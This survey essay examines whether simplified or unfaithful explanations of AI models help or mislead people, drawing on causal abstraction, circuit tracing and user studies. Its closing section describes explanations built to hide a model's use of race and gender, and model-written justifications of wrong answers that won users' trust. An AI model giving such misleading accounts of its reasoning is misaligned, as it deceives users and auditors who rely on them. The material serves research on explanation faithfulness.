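| If $y$ isn't negative, raising $x$ raises the output. | Yes |

The formula alone doesn't show which of the first two statements the analyst has evidence for. Suppose the analyst fits a linear surrogate to inputs spread evenly over a square, with $x$ and $y$ each between $-s$ and $s$. Positive and negative values of $5xy$ cancel, so the best fit is $x + y$ whatever the size of the square. The share of the variation in the model's output that it accounts for is

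$$R^2 = \frac{6}{6 + 25s^2}$$

This is 0.96 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.19 for $s = 1$. The analyst gets the same formula from both squares, but the formula describes the model well in the small square and badly in the large one.

Explanations that give each input a single score have a related problem. Starting from (0, 0), raising $x$ to 1 adds 1 to the output if $y$ is still 0, and 6 if $y$ is already 1. The Shapley method averages these and gives $x$ a score of 3.5. It gives $y$ the same score, and the two add up to the full 7. Both scores are correct by the method's definition. But someone who expects the output to fall by 3.5 when $x$ returns to 0 and $y$ stays at 1 will be wrong, because it falls by 6. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn that importance rankings may fail to capture the nonlinear relationships a model uses.

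### A description can be coarse and still true

Schuster and Boge also say that an explanation becomes less faithful as it becomes more abstract, and that only a complete description of the model is fully faithful. But under the theory of causal abstraction, a description can leave out nearly everything about a network and still be exactly right about what it includes.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the idea with a network that adds three digits. They want to know whether it adds the first two and then the third. If it does, some group of neurons should hold the sum of the first two. They test this with an interchange intervention, which works as follows:

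1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 9, and record the activity of the chosen neurons.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activity.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It takes 4 + 5 from the second run and the 3 from the first, which makes 12. The network should also output 12.

A network that added the last two digits first, and held their sum in those neurons, would output 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. The test can therefore distinguish two methods that always give the same answers when nothing is swapped. One swap isn't enough, though, because both methods give 12 if the second run uses 4, 5 and 6, as in the 2021 paper's example. The match has to hold for every pair of inputs, and three digits from 0 to 9 make a million pairs. The neurons that are supposed to hold the third digit need the same test.

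The general condition is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same result as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), the algorithm then matches the network in what would happen under each intervention as well as in what does happen.

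One example is a network of thirteen variables that takes four inputs, each a one or a zero. An analyst can describe it with seven variables: the four inputs, whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. This description is true, though it leaves out how the network makes the comparisons.

Such a description is easy to get wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. The network computes how far the first number exceeds the second, how far the second exceeds the first (using zero for either difference if it is negative), and the sum of the two numbers. It then adds these three results and halves the total. For 3 and 8, it gets 0, 5 and 11, and outputs 8. The paper presents "check which number is larger, then output that one" as an abstraction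 of this network.

But the description fails the interchange test. When the network gets 8 and 3, its first two results are 5 and 0. If these replace the first two results in the run on 3 and 8, the algorithm outputs 3, because it now treats the first number as the larger. The network still outputs 8, because 5 + 0 + 11 is also 16. So the description gives the right output for every pair of numbers but gets the mechanism wrong. An equally short description, "Find the gap between the numbers, add it to their sum and halve the result", passes the test.

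Leaving out detail can make an explanation more accurate. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more specific than "because the target was red", but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. The less specific explanation is better because it avoids this suggestion and is still true.

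### Real networks fit simple algorithms only partly

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger trained GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tried the addition test on it. Through layer 4 the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, "first two, then the third" described the network better than the other two orders, but no order fully matched it.

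A partial match is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of the swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They suggest using different algorithms for different inputs, and for the remaining inputs saying only that the network takes in the numbers and outputs their total. That last description is always true but explains nothing, so they also measure how many inputs get a more informative one. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms matched the network perfectly on at most half of the inputs, while one combination matched it on 75% and another on 88%.

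These combinations avoid falsehood by leaving inputs unexplained when no algorithm fits them. But Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to algorithms by checking where each one worked, so the groups may not follow any rule a reader could learn.

The test also depends on how freely the analyst may translate between levels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that if the analyst may use any translation, however complicated, then any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, 100% of the swaps matched an algorithm for a task, even though the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The models had learned nothing, so the match came from the translation. Analysts usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but there is growing evidence that networks don't store all information linearly.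 Anyone who claims that a description is faithful at its own level therefore needs to state which translations they allowed.

### Toy surrogate models

Most explanations that people receive have never been tested this way. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses very simple surrogates of a whole system, such as a shallow decision tree or a short list of rules, and compares them to the toy models scientists use. In one example, researchers extracted a single decision tree from a black-box model that sorted patients into high and low risk of diabetes.

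The labels at the ends of a shallow tree's branches can determine whether the tree is false or only incomplete. Of the lender's 100 applicants, 20 had enough income but high debt, and the model approved only the 8 of them with long tenure. A tree that leaves out tenure puts all 20 on one branch. If that branch is labelled "refused", the tree is wrong about 8 people. A tree of the same size with the label "12 of 20 refused" is right about the group, though it doesn't show which 12 were refused.

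Páez argues that toy surrogates don't fit the usual kinds of idealization. They aren't Galilean, because nobody plans to restore the missing detail, and restoring it would recreate the black box. Páez also denies that they are minimalist, because a minimalist model has to contain the factors that actually make a difference, but fitting methods can produce many different surrogates that are equally accurate. Páez concludes that a toy surrogate is valuable because it helps people use and manipulate the target model.

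That argument shows that a good fit doesn't identify the difference-makers, but there may still be some to find. If two trees fit equally well and only one uses cholesterol, a developer can change a patient's cholesterol value in the model's input and see whether the output changes.

Another of Páez's examples is a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial, based only on age and past failures to appear in court. On data from 165,000 cases, it did about as well as black-box models given 64 facts. But the researchers fitted the checklist to the court data, not to the black-box models' decisions. It misdescribes nothing when used to replace those models, but presenting it as an explanation of them would imply that they use only those two facts, and the checklist's accuracy is no evidence for that.

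### Replacement models with an explicit remainder

Researchers who trace computation inside language models have a way to mark what they can't explain. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer model with transcoders, the more readable components described earlier, and graphed how the transcoders' features influence each other and the output.

Transcoders are imperfect copies, so the researchers add error nodes. In a simplified example, if a layer outputs 10 on some prompt and its transcoder outputs 7, an error node adds the missing 3. With these corrections, the replacement reproduces the original exactly, but only on that one input, because the errors differ for every input, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Without them, the largest replacement model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's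 on only 50% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the work.

An explanation that used 7 in place of 10 would be false. "These features contribute 7, and something unidentified contributes 3" omits detail but gives the correct total. But the features may still produce the 7 by a different mechanism from the network's, as the transcoders did in the toy logic problem.

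The graphs leave out other things too. The method takes the model's attention pattern as given, so a graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also keeps at most the 7,500 most influential features, and says that researchers often prune graphs further for display. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges the limitation, saying that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

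The error nodes guarantee an exact match on the prompt, so that match is no evidence that the graph is right. Researchers instead report how much of the graph runs through error nodes, using two common scores that can differ widely. The completeness score is the share of influence arriving at each step that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the final output that traces all the way back to the prompt. If each of three consecutive steps gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

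*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a language model and kept using the transcoders trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because the error nodes absorbed what the transcoders could no longer represent. Someone who looked only at completeness might not have noticed that the transcoders explained much less of the model's computation.

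The unexplained part can be larger than the explained part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on how a small language model matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of this behavior, but the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means recovering the model's full performance. Removing the error nodes, which hold the activity that the features don't capture, severely disrupted the model.

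In image generation, people can see some of what a replacement loses. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 components of an image generator with transcoders and added no error correction. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The transcoders may be good enough for studying how the model lays out a scene, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted to know how the model draws small objects.

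### Simplified models that diverge on new data

A simplification can look harmless because of the inputs people tested it on. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They then compressed the numbers that determine where the model looks for that bracket, keeping only the directions in which they varied most.

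With four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version differed from it considerably. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the compression kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost the finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings.

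Another simplification, which forced the model to look at only one earlier bracket at a time, erred in the opposite direction. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone who used the simplified version to predict the original's accuracy on these strings would have guessed too high.

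Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. When they simplified one component, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the program, agreement with the original model on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for programming languages the model hadn't seen. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger differences.

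*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a follow-up test on a network that had learned to detect one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. So the parts of a network that vary least aren't necessarily the least important.

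Deleting dimensions can make an explanation false as well as incomplete, because the simplified network still gives an answer for every input. Anyone who uses it in place of the original assumes that the deleted dimensions don't matter. That assumption was nearly true for the familiar bracket patterns and false for the new ones. The surrogate $x + y$ fails at (1, 1) for the same reason.

### Is anything false being valued?

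Many explanations that seem both useful and unfaithful contain nothing false once it is clear exactly what they mean. The statement about Ana's debt is one example. A LIME formula can also be approximately true if its reader knows which inputs it covers.

Some explanations are unfaithful to the model because they describe something other than the model. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to explain to the person acting on a recommendation why it makes sense, and sometimes to put "contextual plausibility" ahead of full algorithmic detail. Their example is a system that recommends changing a patient's dose and gives importance scores like "kidney function +0.15". They argue that clinicians need medical reasoning instead. "This patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly" could be true and more useful than the score. But it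 describes the patient, and if the model didn't use that fact, it would be false to present it as the model's reason. Meske and colleagues also ask how to keep such explanations faithful.

The best remaining case for falsehood is a surrogate that people can run. Like the models of evolution that Potochnik defends, it can't leave every difficult assumption blank. But people can also use a rule that sometimes gives no answer, as Pîslar and colleagues do. For the lender, such a rule might be:

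- Income below 40: refused.
- Income of at least 40 and debt of at most 10: approved.
- Income of at least 40 and debt above 10: depends on something else.

This rule predicts 80 of the 100 cases, all correctly, while the surrogate without tenure predicts all 100 and gets 8 wrong. The new rule therefore gives up 12 correct predictions to avoid 8 false ones. It's also safer for an auditor, who would know to ask what the "something else" was and would find out if it was the applicant's ethnic group.

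An analyst can write such a rule only after finding out where the simple one fails, and for a large network nobody may know that. In that case, nobody chose the surrogate's errors for their benefit. An analyst who does know would have to defend the false version by showing that some reader does better with "refused" than with "depends on something else".

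## Do people do better with simpler but less faithful explanations?

An experiment could settle whether anyone does better with "refused" than with "depends on something else". None of the experiments described here made that comparison, and none shows that unfaithfulness itself helped people. Several found that people did better with coarser or less detailed explanations, but the benefit came from the explanations' brevity or from true information they contained. In the study that came closest to varying faithfulness alone, people did worse when faithfulness fell far enough.

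### What an adequate test needs

Suppose a researcher teaches three groups of people the lender's rule and asks them to predict its decisions on the same 100 applicants as before. All three groups learn the same correct rule for 80 applicants, but each group learns something different about the other 20, who have enough income but high debt.

| Group | What it learns about those 20 | Correct predictions out of 100 |
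|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Approved after five years in the job, otherwise refused | 90 |
| False short rule | Refused | 92 |
| True short rule | Usually refused | 92 |

These made-up figures assume that people apply the short rules perfectly but find the full rule confusing enough to get one applicant in ten wrong. The false short rule then beats the full rule, and a study that compared only those two might seem to show that the falsehood helped. But the true short rule does just as well as the false one, because people who learn "usually refused" will predict refusal every time, so the gain comes entirely from brevity. With "depends on something else" instead of "usually refused", they would have to guess and would get about 90 right.

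The choice of test cases can also change which rule does best. If half of the 100 applicants in the test had high debts, with the same share approved, both short rules would get 60% of those 50 right. Each short rule's total would fall to 80, and the full rule would do better.

To show that less faithful explanations help people, a study has to vary faithfulness while keeping the explanation's length and format and the model's accuracy the same. It also has to measure what people can do with an explanation, because how much they like it is a poor guide to how much it helps them. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), rules satisfied people most, but counterfactual explanations improved their performance. A common measure is whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses it to test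 language models' explanations of themselves. The test should include cases the model gets wrong, since explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes.

Few studies meet these conditions, because simplifying an explanation usually changes several things at once. *Incremental XAI* (2024) notes that showing fewer attributes reduces mental effort but also limits what an explanation can express. If people then do better, either change could be the reason.

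Comparisons of existing explanation methods have the same problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Colin and colleagues, people sometimes understood an image classifier less well when the explanations were more faithful. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so the more faithful explanations may just have been harder to read.

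Other researchers controlled how correct the explanations were, but made them either right or plainly wrong. Morrison and colleagues, for example, found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Baer and colleagues point out that such results might reflect a change in how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it.

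### Varying fidelity alone

Baer and colleagues' own experiment avoids most of these problems. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each made of 200 points, and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. Each curve had a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, added somewhere along it, and which one it was determined the curve's class. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't find the important part by eye and needed the heat map that came with the curve.

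For one group, the heat map highlighted the right part. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways by about 4.5, 9 or 13.5 points, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right part. The heat maps otherwise looked the same. Everyone practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it. Guessing would get 10 of these right on average.

| Overlap with the right part | Average correct predictions out of 20 | People who could name the pattern |
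|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.8 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 12.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 10.5 | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with heat maps at 70% and 55% fidelity than with correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no real difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The data fit anything from a loss of three correct answers to a gain of about a third of one, so they don't show whether a small loss of fidelity is harmless.

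Individual scores show that lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. With correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 predictions right. The other 28 didn't get a good grasp of the AI, and many of them did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right.

Many people given less faithful explanations didn't realize how poorly they understood the AI. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

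This is good evidence that unfaithfulness alone doesn't help, but weaker evidence against deliberate idealization, because the shifted heat maps weren't simpler than the correct ones and their errors served no purpose. The gas law leaves out forces that hardly matter in a thin gas, whereas a shifted heat map hides part of what determined the AI's answer. Strevens and Potochnik would both expect that to do harm.

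The study also had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether the bad ones were worse than having none or just useless. Because the simulated AI was always right, a heat map that was true to the AI was also true to the task. An experiment with heat maps that were true to only the AI or only the task could test whether people sometimes do better with an explanation that fits the world and not the model.

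### Leaving out detail without saying anything false

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways of simplifying explanations in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. The explanations came from small sets of logical rules, so there was no black box. Under one rule, roughly, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

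- **Merging** replaces a particular detail with a broader one. An explanation for a flower that grows in water would give "water or mud" as its habitat.
- **Removing** drops a detail that doesn't distinguish any of the cases. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation doesn't mention them.

The 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then judged six new ones without explanations. People whose explanations had merged details made fewer errors than people with the full explanations, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details alone didn't clearly improve accuracy. People who got both simplifications answered faster than those with the full explanations.

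The groups were small and uneven, with 15 people in one and 44 in another, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The simplification that improved accuracy, "water or mud", is correct for every flower the rule could apply to. Leaving out the spiky leaves makes the rule correct only for flowers like those in the study, and it would wrongly predict a scent for some flowers with smooth leaves.

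Merging may also have helped by adding information. Someone who reads that a flower has a scent partly because it grows in water doesn't know whether mud would do as well. From the merged explanation, "water or mud", they learn that it would. That explanation is less specific about the flower, but it gives more of the rule that people were tested on.

### An imperfect surrogate that helped people

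The most striking success for an imperfect surrogate comes from Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then fitted a linear surrogate to its answers on about 13,700 other reviews. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 88.2% of them.

Participants tried to edit reviews so that the classifier would be less confident or change its answer, without changing what the reviewer had experienced. While they practiced, some saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw them highlighted according to their weights in the surrogate, and some also saw a list of the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each class. Everyone then edited new reviews without any explanation. Each group had about 25 people.

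| Explanation during practice | Reviews whose classification changed in the test | Average drop in the classifier's confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Surrogate's word weights | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Surrogate's word weights and word list | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The advantage of the word list over no explanation is clear. The advantage of the weights alone could be due to chance.

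People succeeded because many of the words on the list did influence the classifier, not because of the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate was wrong about how a word affected the classifier, edits based on that word would have tended to fail. The form of the explanation probably mattered too, since people can remember a list and reuse it on a new review, while LIME's highlights concern only the review in front of them. Arora and colleagues didn't measure whether LIME was more faithful than the surrogate on these reviews, so their results don't show a less faithful explanation working better than a more faithful one.

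The list helped people change the classifier's answers but not predict them. People who had it predicted correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for people with no explanation, and none of the other explanations made a clear difference to prediction either. People can change an answer if they know some of the words that push the classifier one way, but to predict an answer they have to weigh all the words in a review against each other.

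Arora and colleagues ran the same test on a linear classifier, using its true weights as a perfectly faithful explanation. During practice, people who saw the weights changed the classification of 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people who didn't. In the test, without the weights on screen, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. This shows that people can fail to retain a perfectly faithful explanation, but not that the imperfect surrogate was better, because the two classifiers are different.

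### Too much true information

Older experiments found that full and accurate information can hinder people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In most of them, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but some people had a model that used only two of the facts while others had one that used all eight, and only some could see the model's formula.

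People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow them any more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and no formula, even though following them would have improved their estimates.

Surprisingly, people who could see the formula stayed closer to a bad prediction than people who couldn't. The prediction was for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it much too high because their formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and a second one with 750 others and lower prices gave the same result.

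The formula was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful. The people who did better had no explanation, rather than a false one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people and kept them from noticing the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, some people got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared, even though the formula was as faithful as before.

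The study's materials would also have allowed an experiment that the researchers didn't run. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, the two-fact and eight-fact models made identical predictions after rounding. A researcher could therefore have shown the two-fact formula to people who were using the eight-fact model. They would probably have predicted the model better than people who saw its real formula, because the shorter formula was easier to use. But truthfully telling them that "these two facts nearly always settle the price" would have helped them just as much. Anyone who believed that the model used only two facts would also have gone wrong on another unusual apartment in the test, where the two models disagreed.

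Kulesza and colleagues came closer to testing infidelity, but with only 17 people. Their music recommender picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs using 100 decision trees. To vary the soundness of the song explanations, the researchers showed some people a sample of the real trees, others one tree fitted to imitate all 100, and others a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness by changing how much else they explained, including whether people got an overview of the whole system.

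The group given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender. The group given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average, and the group given sound but incomplete ones had some of the worst scores. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. But when completeness was equally high, people understood the recommender better with sounder explanations.

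One result does seem to favor the less sound explanations. More people understood how the recommender picked *artists* when the explanation of how it picked *songs* was simpler. People whose song sheets showed the real trees looked at the other sheets less, so the simplified song sheets probably left more attention for those other sheets, which were true. Brevity explains this benefit, and it concerned a part of the system that the researchers hadn't simplified in the same way.

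The scoring also makes the study hard to use as a test of unfaithful explanations. It counted "the computer follows a single path through a decision tree" as a mistake, although the simplified song sheets showed roughly that, so people could lose points for believing the sheets. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the recommender works, but it doesn't show whether people could predict the recommender's choices. The simplest sheets also reduced trust. One participant complained, "It says loudness again", and the three lowest trust ratings came from the group that used them.

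### When a heat map reveals the answer

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied how people use heat maps to predict an image classifier's choices. For each of 89 photographs, participants guessed which of two labels, one correct and one wrong, the classifier had picked. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier.

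Without heat maps, people chose the correct label 73% of the time, which suggests that they expected the classifier to see what they saw. Heat maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. (Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, report that in their own earlier work, heat maps made it harder for people to make sense of a classifier's mistakes.)

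The overall benefit depends on how often the classifier errs. It was wrong on 59 of the 89 photographs, far more often than most classifiers that people would choose to use. If $q$ is the share of photographs it gets wrong, the average effect in percentage points is

$$14q - 3(1-q)$$

On average, the heat maps improve people's predictions by about 8 points for the photographs in the study. For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the same heat maps would make predictions worse by 1.3 points. The break-even point is an error rate of about 18%, but this is approximate because the loss of 3 points is a rough estimate.

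All the heat maps came from the same method, and Yang and colleagues didn't vary how faithful they were to the classifier. But their theory of how people read heat maps suggests how a false one could help. They propose that people compare the heat map with the areas they would have marked themselves to justify each label. For two labels $A$ and $B$, the theory gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{map})}{P(B \mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times e^{\lambda(s_A - s_B)}$$

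where $P(A)$ is how likely people thought label $A$ was before they saw the map, $s_A$ is how similar the map is to the one they would have drawn for $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking).

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a quill beside it, and people think there is a 70% chance that the classifier's label was "toaster". The heat map mostly covers the quill. Its similarity to the map they would have drawn is 0.8 for "quill" and 0.2 for "toaster". If $\lambda$ is 3, the odds of "quill" rise from 0.43 to 2.6, which is a probability of 72%. If the classifier's label was "quill", the heat map has helped.

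But the classifier might have labeled the photograph "toaster" because toasters and quills happened to appear together in its training data. A faithful heat map would still cover the quill and lead people to the wrong prediction, while a false one drawn around the toaster would lead them to the right prediction. By the usual measure of understanding, people would do better with the unfaithful explanation.

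They would do better only because the false heat map revealed the label. The word highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined similarly revealed whether an answer was right. Telling people that the label was "toaster" would work just as well, and the faithful heat map could then show them that the classifier had relied on the quill.

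## How do explanations mislead the people who rely on them?

An explanation is misleading if it leads its user to a false belief or unwarranted reliance that matters for their purpose. A fidelity score can't show whether this happens, because it depends on what the user needs to know and what they conclude. In some of the experiments below, people made mistakes with explanations that were nearly or even perfectly faithful.

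### Leaving out the forbidden factor

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to get people to trust a model that didn't deserve it. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, using court data on about 32,000 people. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous jail stays and failures to appear in court. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. Its predictions were correct for 83% of defendants.

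The model was really a readable set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
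| Explanation with none of those four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten people per group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to put down to chance. The fidelity scores couldn't be used to spot the misleading explanations, because the most trusted explanation agreed with the model almost as often as the one that revealed what the model was doing.

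An explanation that omits race and gender can still have high fidelity, because other facts about a defendant carry information about both. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose everyone in some ethnic group lives in one postcode, nobody else lives there, and a lender refuses the whole group. The explanation "The lender refuses people from that postcode" then matches the lender's decision on every real applicant. A developer could expose the difference by changing only the postcode on an application, but no sample of real applications would show it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) treats this as a general barrier for post hoc methods that work with any model, because without assumptions about causes, observed data can't establish whether an explanation is fair.

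The most trusted explanation was an almost entirely true description of which defendants the model classified as risky. The researchers had even told participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but participants still wrongly inferred that the model didn't use race. Six other students could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

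### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation method can serve some people worse than others without anyone intending harm. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the fidelity of four methods between groups of people, using data on income, bar exams, hospital deaths and reoffending.

The largest gaps appeared when LIME explained neural networks. On the bar exam data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, it differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the hospital and reoffending data, no LIME gap in these measures of agreement was above 2.4 points. Surrogates for whole models did somewhat better, with the worst-served group at most 13.5 points below average. Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so a user who checked only that figure would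 have missed the gaps between groups.

The worse explanations don't always go to the smaller group. On the income data, explanations for one sex were 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below those for the other sex. This is possible only if the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the people, as men do in that dataset, so men must have received the worse explanations.

Brevity seems to be part of the problem. On the hospital data, LIME's gaps grew when it could use fewer features. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had no gaps when it used every feature, but did when the researchers limited it to some of them. Anyone who defends short explanations as easier to use should therefore check which people the shortening harms.

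Balagopalan and colleagues tried several fixes:

- Fitting LIME's surrogates a second time, with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong, narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets.
- Giving every group equal weight when fitting decision trees mostly didn't help.
- Training a fairer black box cut one tree's gap on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But by another measure, which looks at how well the tree ranks people, the gap was 7.0 points, compared with 5.8 before.
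- Removing every feature that carried information about sex brought the gaps in agreement on the hospital data down to 0.6 points or less. The equivalent step on the bar exam data produced models that made the same prediction for everyone.

It isn't clear how much these gaps change real decisions. In a simulation of law school admissions, larger gaps in fidelity led to larger gaps in how accurately a simulated admissions officer judged men and women, which amounted to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But the researchers took their figures for how explanations sway people from a study of a different task, and they say studies with real people need to confirm the result.

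### Reassurance without information

Some explanations contain nothing that could be unfaithful. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad. The app, a mock-up with no working algorithm, recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

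Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in both the group with real explanations and the group with empty ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none.

The groups were tiny, and the supposedly empty explanations had some content. According to one of them, the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who took the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may simply have believed the explanation. The feeling of understanding is harder to dismiss, since those eight people had learned nothing about how the algorithm worked.

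Fluent text can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged an AI's answers to hard exam questions, and half of the answers were wrong. A different model had written some of the explanations afterwards to argue that the answer was right. In 83% of cases, people found these helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the text that the AI itself had generated while working on the question.

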